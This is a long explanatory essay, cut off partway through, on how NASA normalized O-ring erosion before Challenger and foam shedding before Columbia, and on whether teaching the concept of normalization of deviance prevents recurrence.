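# Columbia's foam strikes and whether naming normalization of deviance prevents it from happening again

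## Normalization of deviance and the shuttle: what the terms mean

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and all seven crew members died. NASA had known about damage in those joints since 1981. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia disintegrated on its way back to Earth, also killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, and NASA had known for two decades that foam fell off.

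The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses Vaughan's phrase for the histories of both accidents. The phrase had been in print for seven years when the pattern it describes killed a second NASA crew. Whether naming the pattern helps depends on exactly what the name refers to, and understanding that takes some knowledge of the shuttle and NASA's paperwork.

### The vehicle

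At launch, a shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter, a large external tank, and two solid-fuel boosters. The orbiter carried the crew and later landed on a runway. The tank fed the orbiter's engines with liquid hydrogen at −423°F and liquid oxygen at −297°F. Without insulation, the propellants would have boiled, and ice would have built up on the tank and could have broken off and hit the orbiter. So the manufacturer sprayed an inch or two of foam over large areas of the tank. Workers shaped thicker pieces by hand over some of the fittings. These pieces included the bipod ramps, which were wedges of foam near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter.

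The orbiter's thermal protection system, which kept it from burning during re-entry, consisted of about 30,000 heat-resistant tiles and, along the leading edges of the wings, panels of a hard grey material called reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC). A thumbnail could mark parts of this covering. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the designers required it to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly that of a penny falling one foot. This made sense only if almost nothing would ever hit the orbiter. A separate requirement did forbid the tank to shed debris from its critical zone, so falling foam breached NASA's own specification from the first flight.

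NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising cheap and frequent flights. According to the Board, the original economic case was based on 50 missions a year. In July 1982, after four flights, President Reagan declared that the shuttles would from then on be "fully operational". In 1985 they flew nine times, and preparing an orbiter for its next flight took an average of 67 days; planners in 1975 had projected ten working days. In the Board's view, the shuttle was always an experimental vehicle. Many things go wrong on every flight of such a vehicle, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

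### How NASA judged a known problem

The main forum for those decisions was the Flight Readiness Review, a formal series of meetings before each launch at which managers certified that the hardware was fit to fly and that known problems were acceptable. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, described four levels of review, starting with Level IV, where contractors certified their own hardware in writing. NASA's project managers reviewed the hardware at Level III; those for the boosters worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The shuttle program manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston was responsible for Level II. A senior official from headquarters chaired Level I about two weeks before launch.

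NASA could label a problem from the previous flight an In-Flight Anomaly. Before the next launch, a particular NASA organization then had to either resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA could therefore close an anomaly without fixing it if someone made a good enough case that it was harmless.

NASA called a problem "in-family" if it had experienced, analyzed and understood it before, and "out-of-family" if the problem was new or fell outside the expected range. Under the official definition, which the Board reproduced, even performance outside the permitted limits could count as in-family if it had happened before and the program specifically approved it. "Accepted risk" meant a known threat that NASA could not completely remove, whose circumstances it thought unlikely to recur, and which it chose to tolerate. "Not a safety-of-flight issue" was the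 stronger claim that the problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle.

NASA introduced the in-family label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. The Board pointed out that familiar problems then got less. Each of these labels except "out-of-family" also presupposes that NASA understood the problem. The Board concluded that engineers understood what was happening with both the O-rings and the foam, but never understood why.

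### The O-rings, 1977 to 1986

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed every joint. Putty in front of the rings was supposed to shield them from heat. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint bent open when it should have closed. Engineers at Marshall objected to the design in writing, Thiokol doubted that the effect mattered, and the design stayed. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. Nobody raised it at the Level I review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had flexed, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle.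 A waiver three months later allowed flights to continue, and managers kept treating the backup as sound in all but the worst cases.

In February 1984 the damage recurred, in two joints on one flight. This time Thiokol calculated the most that gas could erode a ring, which was 0.090 inch. A ring with 0.095 inch missing had held pressure in the laboratory, so the margin was about 5 percent. Marshall concluded in its problem report that the erosion was no constraint on future launches.

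A flight in January 1985 took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest yet. Soot got past primary rings, and for the first time a backup ring showed the effect of heat. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". An 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold had been cut to a one-page chart without temperature by the time it reached Level I. After an April flight, inspectors found a primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed. It had eroded 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the backup ring behind it had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for serious flight-safety problems, then waived it for six launches in a row. He attributed the failure to a leak test at too low a pressure, which had let a bad ring through, and said a stronger test would catch the next one.

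On the evening of January 27, 1986, with a freezing night ahead, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Managers at Marshall objected strongly, and Thiokol's executives conferred privately and then recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified to the Commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed, and that the engineers had to show the launch was unsafe but lacked the data to do so.

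Better use of the data available to the people on the call before Challenger's launch would have helped. They compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, which show no pattern on their own. The Commission also included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F.

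### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan found a sequence in this history that repeated from launch to launch. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explained how she had identified it from NASA's documents.

Normalization of deviance begins with an anomaly that people at first take as a sign of possible danger. Engineers analyze it and find that the design can tolerate it. Their analysis produces a number, such as the 0.090 inch of 1984, which becomes a standard. When the next flight returns safely, the decision becomes a precedent. When the damage recurs, engineers compare it with the precedent rather than with the original specification, which allowed no damage. If it is somewhat worse, they repeat the analysis and widen the tolerance. Vaughan called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The Board later compared NASA's experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched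 to hold each larger deviation.

The weakest part of the reasoning is its use of safe flights as evidence. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th launch. If the joint had a 1-in-25 chance of failing on any flight, a run of 24 safe flights would still occur about 38 percent of the time (0.96 to the 24th power), so such a run does very little to rule out a risk that no one would knowingly accept. The risk also varied with temperature, and the earlier flights had hardly tested that effect.

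Not every tolerated flaw is a case of normalized deviance. Engineers often relax requirements for good reasons, such as learning that a part is stronger than they had assumed. Deviance is normalized when they relax a requirement only because no disaster has happened so far, without a tested explanation of the mechanism involved.

Vaughan thought that the sequence alone could not explain why the decline lasted for years, and she added three factors that sustained it. One is the beliefs that a working group builds up as it makes decisions together. The engineers who opposed the launch in January 1986 had themselves written the earlier analyses that found the joints acceptable. On her reading, they had agreed with their managers and had not been bullied into those findings.

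Vaughan used another term, production pressure, to mean more than a boss's deadlines. Engineers learn in training and at work to expect tight budgets and to trade cost and schedule against safety, so such compromises don't feel like wrongdoing. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings, because an expensive booster sank if its parachute failed, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

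She called the last support structural secrecy, a slightly misleading name, since nobody has to hide anything. Division of labor and hierarchy are enough to keep information from people. Thick packets of charts and a day of argument at the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and the doubts were lost along the way. Outside safety reviewers came only occasionally, and saw a problem as serious only if NASA's engineers had already said it was. The evidence also confused the people closest to it. When a flight without damage followed one with damage, a fix seemed to have worked, and once damage became frequent, they saw it as routine.

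### Gamblers or rule-followers

The Rogers Commission had given a harsher account. It found that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and it quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who called this a kind of Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

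Vaughan initially shared this view. She was looking for an example of organizational misconduct, and NASA seemed to fit, she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She then checked the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. A waiver at NASA was a signed document that granted an exception after an extra review, but the Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". Feynman was astonished to read "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because a 1981 procedure required engineers to state whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

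The Board sided with Vaughan in 2003. It argued that someone who plays Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill, and that NASA's managers did not see their launches that way. Still, Feynman's complaint that people read each safe flight as proof of a lower risk and then relaxed the standard is very close to the sequence Vaughan describes. They disagree about whether the people involved knew the risk they were taking.

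Vaughan's account seems strongest for the years up to 1984. By the summer of 1985, some people no longer regarded the damage as normal. In July, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering that a joint failure could be a catastrophe. Vaughan notes that "catastrophe" was a standard NASA category covering more than 700 parts, and that managers would not have read it as an alarm. But in the same memo Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as bureaucratic routine. Not everyone followed the rules, either. NASA required launch constraints to go to Level II, and the Commission found that this one never did.

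Still, people can follow every rule and normalize deviance anyway. NASA's rules required them to analyze an anomaly, justify the next flight and sign for it. The rules did not require anyone to add up the justifications over five years and compare the total with the original design. Each decision was defensible given the one before. If managers had knowingly gambled, the agency could fairly easily replace them and enforce its rules. But stricter enforcement does little about people who already comply and sincerely believe the vehicle is safe. A description of what is happening to them might help.

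### Three degrees of awareness

That is the hope behind teaching the term, and an organization can know about the pattern to quite different degrees.

The lowest degree is *lesson known*, which means that people know about the earlier accident. People at NASA certainly knew about Challenger in 2003. But the lessons someone takes from Challenger may be "watch the O-rings" or "don't launch in the cold", which are correct but don't help with foam strikes.

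With *term taught*, people learn the general pattern, so in principle they can recognize it in a part that has never failed. This is difficult because they have to recognize it as insiders. If Vaughan is right, insiders see a familiar problem supported by a respectable analysis, not a deviance they are excusing.

*Rule attached* means that the organization ties the pattern to a written trigger and to someone who can stop the work. Such a rule might halt launches after any erosion of a seal until an engineer outside the program approves the next one. Nobody then has to notice anything subtle. Mulloy's launch constraint looks like such a rule, except that the person who imposed it could also waive it and was responsible for having the boosters ready.

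The claim that naming normalization of deviance protects against it would gain support if an organization taught the term and then caught a tolerated departure from its standards before it did harm, even though that meant losing money or delaying work. People there would also need to have said on record that they acted because they recognized the pattern. The case would be stronger if a similar organization that had not taught the term let a similar problem continue. The claim would be weaker if people who could define the term still accepted one departure after another, or if organizations stopped in time wherever a rule required it, whether or not anyone there had heard of the term. In the second case, the name might still deserve some credit if it led someone to write the rule.

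Awareness could even do harm, because people who can name the pattern may assume they are immune to it. The Board thought NASA's many reforms after Challenger had similarly contributed to a belief that the system was safe and that the agency understood the foam problem.

The known cases skew toward failure because investigators write long reports on accidents, while hardly anyone writes up a launch that a worried engineer delayed. Successes are also hard to confirm, because nobody finds out whether the launch would have been fine without the delay.

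## How foam loss became routine, 1981 to 2002

Besides the rule against debris from the external tank's critical zone, NASA had a broader requirement that covered the whole shuttle. As reproduced by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it required designers to prevent any shedding that would endanger the crew or vehicle, or that "would adversely impact turnaround operations", the work of preparing an orbiter for its next flight. NASA managers later excused falling foam as merely a turnaround problem, even though the original requirement prohibited shedding that caused such problems.

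The tiles, designed to withstand almost no impact, were safe only if those rules held. On the first flight, STS-1, in April 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that workers replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear the launch had they known how much debris was coming. By the second flight they did know, and it went ahead in November. (Missions did not always fly in numerical order, which is why STS-107, Columbia's last flight, came after STS-113.)

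In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, described the foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk. Large pieces, some a foot long, had come off four or five tanks in a row and damaged the underside of an orbiter. A camera on the next flight confirmed where they came from. NASA wanted to keep launching if it could, Aldrich said, so it discussed with Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, how much damage would be acceptable given the repairs workers could make in the field. By then, the rule against shedding foam was not part of the discussion.

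### A lost ramp and a lost tile

The first known loss of foam from a bipod ramp came on STS-7 in June 1983. Photographs of the discarded tank showed that a 19-by-12-inch piece of the left ramp was missing. NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly. At the next Flight Readiness Review, the managers responsible for the orbiter reported the anomaly closed because workers had repaired the tiles. The closure papers described those repairs in detail, but the Board found nothing in the review documents about preventing foam loss.

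The worst debris damage before Columbia's last flight was not caused by foam. It happened in December 1988, when debris hit the orbiter Atlantis about 85 seconds into STS-27R. The next day, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the underside with a camera on the robotic arm. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, thought it looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. After landing, inspectors counted 707 dings, 298 of them more than an inch across. One tile was missing, and re-entry had damaged the structure underneath. That tile happened to sit over a thick aluminum plate that covered an antenna. Gibson later told the Board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

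The debris was probably ablator, a heat-shielding coating, from the nose cap of the right booster. NASA switched to an improved ablator and closed the matter before the next mission. This was one of the few repairs in the record that fixed a source of debris, but it didn't address the more general problem. The team that reviewed the damage had recommended that NASA actively look for design changes to eliminate sources of debris or limit the harm they could do. It had also observed that attention to tile damage rose and fell with the severity of the latest case, and that better records would make trends easier to follow. According to the Board, NASA did not improve its monitoring.

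STS-27R established that debris could strip off a tile and that the crew's survival could depend on which tile it was, even though an engineer in 1989 could fairly have pointed out that the debris was booster ablator, not tank foam.

### The labels change, 1990 to 1993

After STS-32R, in January 1990, photographs showed five holes in the foam around the middle of the tank, the largest 28 inches across and reaching into the left bipod ramp. Engineers suspected that gas trapped in pockets under the foam had built up pressure and popped it off. They poked small holes in the foam to let the gas out and closed the anomaly. Experiments for the Board thirteen years later suggested that other mechanisms might be involved.

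In December 1990, STS-35 lost about ten patches of foam from a flange on the tank. Inspectors found more damage than average on the orbiter's underside. The External Tank Project, the office at Marshall that managed the tank, nevertheless closed the anomaly, saying that tile damage had not increased and that the loss was "not a safety-of-flight concern". The Board found that foam was first described as a turnaround issue that same year. NASA was still trying to reduce the shedding by drilling more vent holes and improving how workers applied the foam.

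The next slip came after STS-42, in January 1992, when NASA for the first time launched the following mission with a foam anomaly still open. STS-42 had come back with 159 hits, probably from two pieces of foam that had each left a hole 8 to 12 inches wide. NASA declared an anomaly and later described it as unexplained or isolated.

That mission, STS-45, returned in the spring with two gouges in the reinforced carbon-carbon on the leading edge of its right wing, a part critical to the crew's survival. The larger gouge measured 1.9 inches by 1.6, and the damage exposed the material under the surface coating. NASA closed the anomaly as "unexplained", but "most likely orbital debris". Its safety office was still raising concerns two days before the next launch, but managers cleared the flight without knowing what had hit the wing. Laboratory tests later found traces of stainless steel, aluminum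 and titanium in the panel, which didn't settle where the object had come from. There is no evidence that foam made these gouges.

In June 1992 STS-50 lost a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring about 26 by 10 inches. One gouge in the orbiter's tiles was 9 inches long, 4.5 wide and half an inch deep, the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two offices opened anomalies and closed them for incompatible reasons. The Integration Office in Houston, which dealt with hazards that crossed from one part of the shuttle to another, called the damage an "accepted flight risk" two days before the next launch. Its analysis, Hazard Report 37, described the damage as shallow and blamed inadequate venting of the foam. The External Tank Project held that foam loss was not a safety issue. Engineers had already added vent holes after STS-32R, and a bigger piece had now come off, which cast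 doubt on both positions.

By 1993, NASA was treating past foam loss as a reason to accept more of it. Foam came off the tank on STS-56 and STS-58 that year, and STS-56 had tile damage over a large area. NASA opened anomalies for both flights and closed them partly because the debris was "in-family", meaning within the range it had seen before.

### STS-87 and the return to average

NASA's most serious attempt to fix the foam followed STS-87 in November 1997. According to *Debris/Ice/TPS Assessment and Integrated Photographic Analysis of Shuttle Mission STS-87* (Katnik, 1998), the inspection team at Kennedy Space Center found 308 hits on Columbia's tiles, 132 of them an inch or larger, compared with program averages of 143 and 31. The deepest gouge on the underside was an inch and a half deep, and re-entry had glazed some of the damaged tile. Large amounts of foam were missing from the tank's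 two thrust panels, near the points where the boosters attach.

The team compared the damage with 72 earlier missions, leaving out eight that had known sources of debris, and judged it "out of family". Katnik also called the foam loss a violation of the program's written requirements, so people at NASA had evidently not forgotten the original rule. But almost every flight violated that rule, and this one stood out because its damage was unusual compared with that of earlier flights.

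The previous mission had shown the same pattern, so the team suspected a recent change in the foam. To reduce its use of chlorofluorocarbons, NASA had replaced the gas that made the machine-sprayed foam expand. The Board later concluded that the new gas caused pressure and stress to build up inside the foam. Workers still sprayed the bipod ramps by hand with the old formula, so the change did not affect them. Samples from the next tank's panels passed their strength tests, but technicians sanded the panels thinner anyway and later added vent holes.

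NASA kept the anomaly open for nine missions while it tried these measures, and foam came off on all nine. After the tenth mission, STS-101, managers decided that sanding and venting had reduced the loss to an "acceptable level" and closed the anomaly. In the Board's view, the work had only returned foam loss to its earlier level.

Engineers spotted a trend after two flights, found a plausible cause and changed the hardware, so this was not simple neglect. But they stopped once the damage had returned to its normal level of about thirty large gouges per flight. The journalist Harwood reported in *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding* (2003) that, at a hearing in April 2003, Board member Scott Hubbard called NASA's list of fixes over 22 years very impressive, then pointed out that the average had barely changed. Scott Sparks, a senior tank engineer at Marshall, blamed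 the difficulty of spraying foam around bolts and ribs without leaving voids. He doubted that the people responsible for the foam had been present when others designed the tank's structure.

The other option was to toughen the orbiter. NASA installed at least 772 tiles with a tougher coating on the orbiters' base heat shields and body flaps, but these tiles conducted too much heat to cover the larger areas.

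### Seven losses in 72 flights

After Columbia was lost, the Board had NASA review all its launch and tank imagery. Of the 113 missions flown, 72 had images clear enough to show whether the left bipod ramp had lost foam. It had on seven of them, or about 10 percent. NASA had not previously known about two of those losses. The CAIB/NASA Accident Investigation Team's *Working Scenario* (2003) estimated the size of each lost piece. The right ramp, which a propellant line partly shields from the airflow, had lost no foam in 66 imaged flights.

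| Flight | Launch | Estimated foam lost (cubic inches) | NASA's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 404 | In-Flight Anomaly |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | 295 | In-Flight Anomaly |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 707 | Two In-Flight Anomalies |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 15 | None; nobody noticed |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 | None; nobody noticed |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 202 | "Action" |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | 1,200 | In-Flight Anomaly, after the accident |

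The count of seven is slightly uncertain. In July 2003 the Accident Investigation Team was still reviewing STS-32R because it could not tell whether the foam had come from the ramp or the area beside it. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia, a high share that the Board attributed to camera coverage. Columbia had carried a camera that photographed the tank since its early flights, and 26 of its 28 missions had usable pictures of the bipod, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30.

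Nobody at NASA had calculated this rate before the accident. The Board found that the agency had not adequately analyzed trends in foam loss. The Board was also surprised at how long it took to assemble the data on request.

### October 2002

On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after the launch of STS-112, a corner of the left ramp, roughly 4 by 5 by 12 inches, came off the tank. It hit a ring that attached one of the boosters and left a dent 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. It was the first ramp loss anyone at NASA had noticed in ten years.

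The specialists who reviewed launch photographs recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew about. The Program Requirements Control Board, a panel of senior shuttle managers, declined. Instead, it assigned the External Tank Project an "action" to find the root cause and propose a remedy. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, chaired the meeting, and Linda Ham, who would lead the management team during Columbia's last flight, attended.

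If the panel had classified the foam loss as an anomaly, the program would have needed an answer before the next launch. The panel instead assigned an action, which needed only a due date, and chose December 5, although STS-113 was scheduled to launch on November 10. The due date later slipped until after the planned return of STS-107. The program had therefore decided to fly both missions before it learned why the foam had come off.

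The Board suspected that the schedule played a part. STS-113 was to bring home a space station crew who would exceed their 180-day limit in orbit if it launched later than early December. The larger deadline was February 19, 2004, when NASA was due to launch a module called Node 2 to show the White House and Congress that it could get the over-budget station under control, as it had promised. Meeting that date required ten flights in under sixteen months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. The Board wrote only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strike.

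James Halsell, a shuttle commander who had overseen launch preparations, defended the decision at the April 2003 hearings as an example of the process working properly, Harwood reported. He said managers already had documented hazards that covered foam striking other parts of the vehicle, and nothing about STS-112 invalidated the reasons for accepting them. The External Tank Project had looked for something different about this tank and found no general fault. Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, thought any strike on the thermal protection system should be treated as an anomaly because the orbiter had no backup for that system. He asked how "in the world" the process had led to a different decision.

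Halsell's account of the procedure is probably accurate, which makes it damaging. The managers asked whether the new loss was worse than the risk they had accepted before. They had accepted that risk in 1992 based on an unconfirmed explanation about venting, and the rules didn't require anyone to reconsider that decision. The Board noted that NASA had a process for updating a hazard analysis when a design changed, but not when something went wrong.

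### The two slides

Jerry Smelser, who managed the External Tank Project, presented the case for flying in two slides at the STS-113 Flight Readiness Review on October 31. The first slide described the missing foam and stated that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue, and that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp.

The "Rationale for Flight" on the second slide falsely stated both that the way workers finished the ramps had not changed since STS-54 and that there had been no changes in design, process or equipment over the last 60 tanks. The ramp's design had changed with the 76th tank. The argument depended on these statements, because a record of safe flights is evidence about the next flight only if the next tank resembles the earlier ones.

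Most of the slide's other points may have been true but did not show that the tank was safe. The workers who built the ramps each had more than 20 years' experience, but they presumably had nearly as much when they built the one that failed. According to the slide, the chance of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights", which, as the Board remarked, could just as well mean that it was as high as ever. The slide's conclusion was that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk.

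NASA's headquarters safety office used 61 flights to estimate a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area again. The figure seems to come from counting one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, or 1 in 122. The Board called it sleight of hand. Including the right ramp, which had never shed foam, halved the apparent rate. Starting the count after STS-50 left out the three earlier losses that NASA knew about. The count also treated flights with no pictures of the ramps as flights with no loss, and it missed two losses in the period, on STS-52 and STS-62, that nobody had noticed. The Board's own estimate of the loss rate was about 10 percent, roughly twelve times higher than 1 in 122. Even a correct estimate would have covered only the chance of foam coming off, not the damage it could do to a wing.

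The associate administrator for safety questioned both the rationale and Hazard Report 37. After discussing it, the participants changed the official description from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" and signed the certificate. The new label was more honest, since it at least implied a threat. But NASA was supposed to understand any risk it accepted, and the tank's managers still had an open assignment to find the cause. Ham, who was present and raised no objection, wrote in an e-mail the following January that the rationale "was lousy then and still is".

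STS-113 launched at night, and no camera recorded whether its foam ramp stayed intact. The readiness documents for STS-107 did not discuss the foam loss on STS-112. Program rules required them to do so only if the loss was classified as an anomaly, and it had been classified as an action.

### What the safe flights could prove

The second slide also stated that foam had caused no "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses. This was Smelser's strongest evidence, and its strength can be calculated.

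Suppose that every flight carries the same risk *p* of a disaster caused by foam, and that the outcome of one flight does not affect another. The chance that *n* flights in a row all escape is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest risk that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 112 flights, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2.6 percent, or one orbiter lost every 38 flights. If the true risk were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The slide counted one flight too many, since STS-113 was the 112th, but the correction barely changes the result. The real risk could have been far lower, but the record couldn't rule out a risk that high, which no one at the meeting would have accepted.

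That limit is a poor guide to what happens when a ramp breaks, because most of those flights had no known ramp loss. The slide listed three cases in which a ramp did break. With *n* = 3, the formula gives a limit of 63 percent, so three harmless losses don't rule out that a ramp loss would destroy the orbiter more often than not.

Including STS-112 raises the number of losses NASA knew of to four and lowers the limit to 53 percent. Someone defending the decision could also argue that ramps must have broken on flights without pictures. At the Board's rate of 10 percent, there would have been about eleven losses by then, all survived, and the limit would still be 24 percent.

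The calculation is weak mainly because it assumes the events are alike. The ramp losses before Columbia's ranged from 1 to 707 cubic inches, and the piece from STS-112 hit a booster. Losing a small piece that misses the wing is hardly a test of what happens when a large piece hits it. The flights also differed because the tank's design had changed. If anything, these limits make the slide's case look stronger than it was. These differences also weaken the comparison with previous flights, because the only way to learn what a large piece of foam would do to a wing was to fire one at a wing, and NASA had not done so.

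### Foam and O-rings compared

The Board found that for both the booster joint and the foam, the first incident NASA tolerated became the precedent for tolerating later ones. NASA also closed out the joint problem in its problem-reporting system the month before Challenger's last launch, and downgraded ramp foam loss from an anomaly to an action three months before Columbia's.

The Board compared STS-112 to the cold launch of January 1985. Each flight produced a surprise that could have stopped the decline. Both times, engineers decided that the conditions were unlikely to recur and that the consequences had not been serious. After the 1985 flight, they realized they needed data on how cold affected O-rings but did not hurry to get it. After STS-112, NASA didn't improve its cameras or test what ramp foam would do to the leading edge of a wing.

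NASA was willing to stop flying for some problems. In the summer of 2002, it grounded the entire fleet after inspectors found problems on Discovery during maintenance, even though every lost week hurt the station schedule. The Board observed that NASA stood down when a fault was obviously connected to losing a mission. Foam and O-rings, however, were seen as nuisances.

The foam and O-ring problems also differed. Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, so erosion was strange when it first appeared. Before the first shuttle flew, however, NASA expected the forces of launch and re-entry to damage tiles, and it budgeted money and time to replace them. Repairs for foam damage could be added to that planned maintenance. The Board even said that tile damage was normalized before launches began. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both the Rogers Commission and the Board, remembered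 it differently. In remarks that Harwood reported, she called tile damage "a huge concern" in the early days and said that people got used to it as they repaired it between flights. Both accounts could be right if NASA expected scratches but feared losing whole tiles.

The other difference is that booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos before Challenger, while the Board looked for similar memos about foam and found none. Yet Sparks and Lee Foster, another senior tank engineer at Marshall, testified that the worry had existed. An Air Force general on the Board asked them whether they had ever thought a piece of foam could be big enough to severely damage the shuttle. Foster said yes, and that they were always worried about a big piece that would take them over the "maintenance item line". They testified two months after the accident, so hindsight may have affected their memory.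 If they remembered correctly, no one put the concern in the kind of document that could delay a launch.

A manager who had learned from Challenger to listen to engineers who object would therefore have found no written objection to the foam. Recognizing the danger required someone to combine twenty years of separate anomaly reports. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, no one had the continuing job of doing so. Responsibility for ramp losses moved between the orbiter's managers and the tank's, and the Integration Office had no standing duty to combine their answers.

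## Columbia's last flight: sixteen days with a known foam strike

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, for a 16-day science mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later worked out that a large piece of the left bipod ramp came off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing a fifth of a second later. Nobody saw the strike as it happened, but engineers at Marshall noticed it in launch footage the next morning.

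The specialists reviewing the footage could not see what damage the foam had done. Cameras at three sites might have shown the impact, but one lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and the third showed only the top of the wing. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in its ascent. That same day their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to look into getting pictures of the wing from the military, which could photograph spacecraft in orbit.

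By the afternoon, before anyone had calculated anything, other people had decided that the strike was unlikely to be dangerous. A manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, e-mailed colleagues that the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) on the wing's leading edge was "extremely resilient" and that the piece looked too small to threaten it. In Houston, managers ending their shift wrote to the next shift that if the debris was foam, "it shouldn't be a problem".

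### The Crater calculation

United Space Alliance classified the strike as out-of-family, and engineers from NASA and its contractors formed the Debris Assessment Team. Under NASA's procedures, the group should have become a "Tiger Team", with a checklist, defined duties and program managers in charge of it. No one gave it that status, and its only instruction was to report by January 24. Managers also decided the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend.

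From the film they estimated that the debris was about 20 inches long and had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second. The Board called these early estimates remarkably accurate. To predict the damage, the engineers used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris will dig into a tile:

*p* = 0.0195 · (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *ρ*^0.27 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *T*^(1/6))

*p* is the depth, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the piece, and *ρ* is its density. *V* is its speed straight into the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density.

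Crater began in 1966 as an equation for micrometeoroids. Engineers later adapted it to tiles and used it mainly on launch days, to judge whether small pieces of ice from the tank were dangerous. The largest piece in the tests it was based on was 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large, though the team believed at the time that it was 640 times as large.

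Other things being equal, depth in the formula grows with *L*^0.45 × *d*^0.55, so a piece 20 inches long and 6 inches across should dig about six times as deep as a test block measuring 3 inches by 1. No one knew whether that relationship held for such large pieces. NASA had never tested any, because people did not believe debris that big could hit the orbiter. Yet the last tests were in 1999, after three known ramp losses, each roughly a hundred or more times the size of the largest test piece.

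Crater predicted that the foam had dug deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers doubted this because Crater had predicted more damage in tests than occurred, and because it ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But the first reason held only for small pieces, and nobody had tested whether the dense layer would stop a large one. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult the more experienced colleagues in California who had just handed the work over to Houston.

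For the RCC, the team had a similar formula that Rockwell had calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted that debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the team's one scenario for a hit on the RCC had an angle of 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and so would not penetrate, and they spent most of their effort on the tiles. Both calculations had pointed to serious damage and the engineers discounted both, so it is hard to blame the whole failure on managers who ignored them.

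### Three requests for pictures

The engineers knew how uncertain their answer was. Some parts of the wing's underside, such as the seal around the landing gear door, were much more vulnerable than others, so the engineers needed to know exactly where the foam had hit. On Sunday, January 19, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the thermal protection system, e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but he never got an answer.

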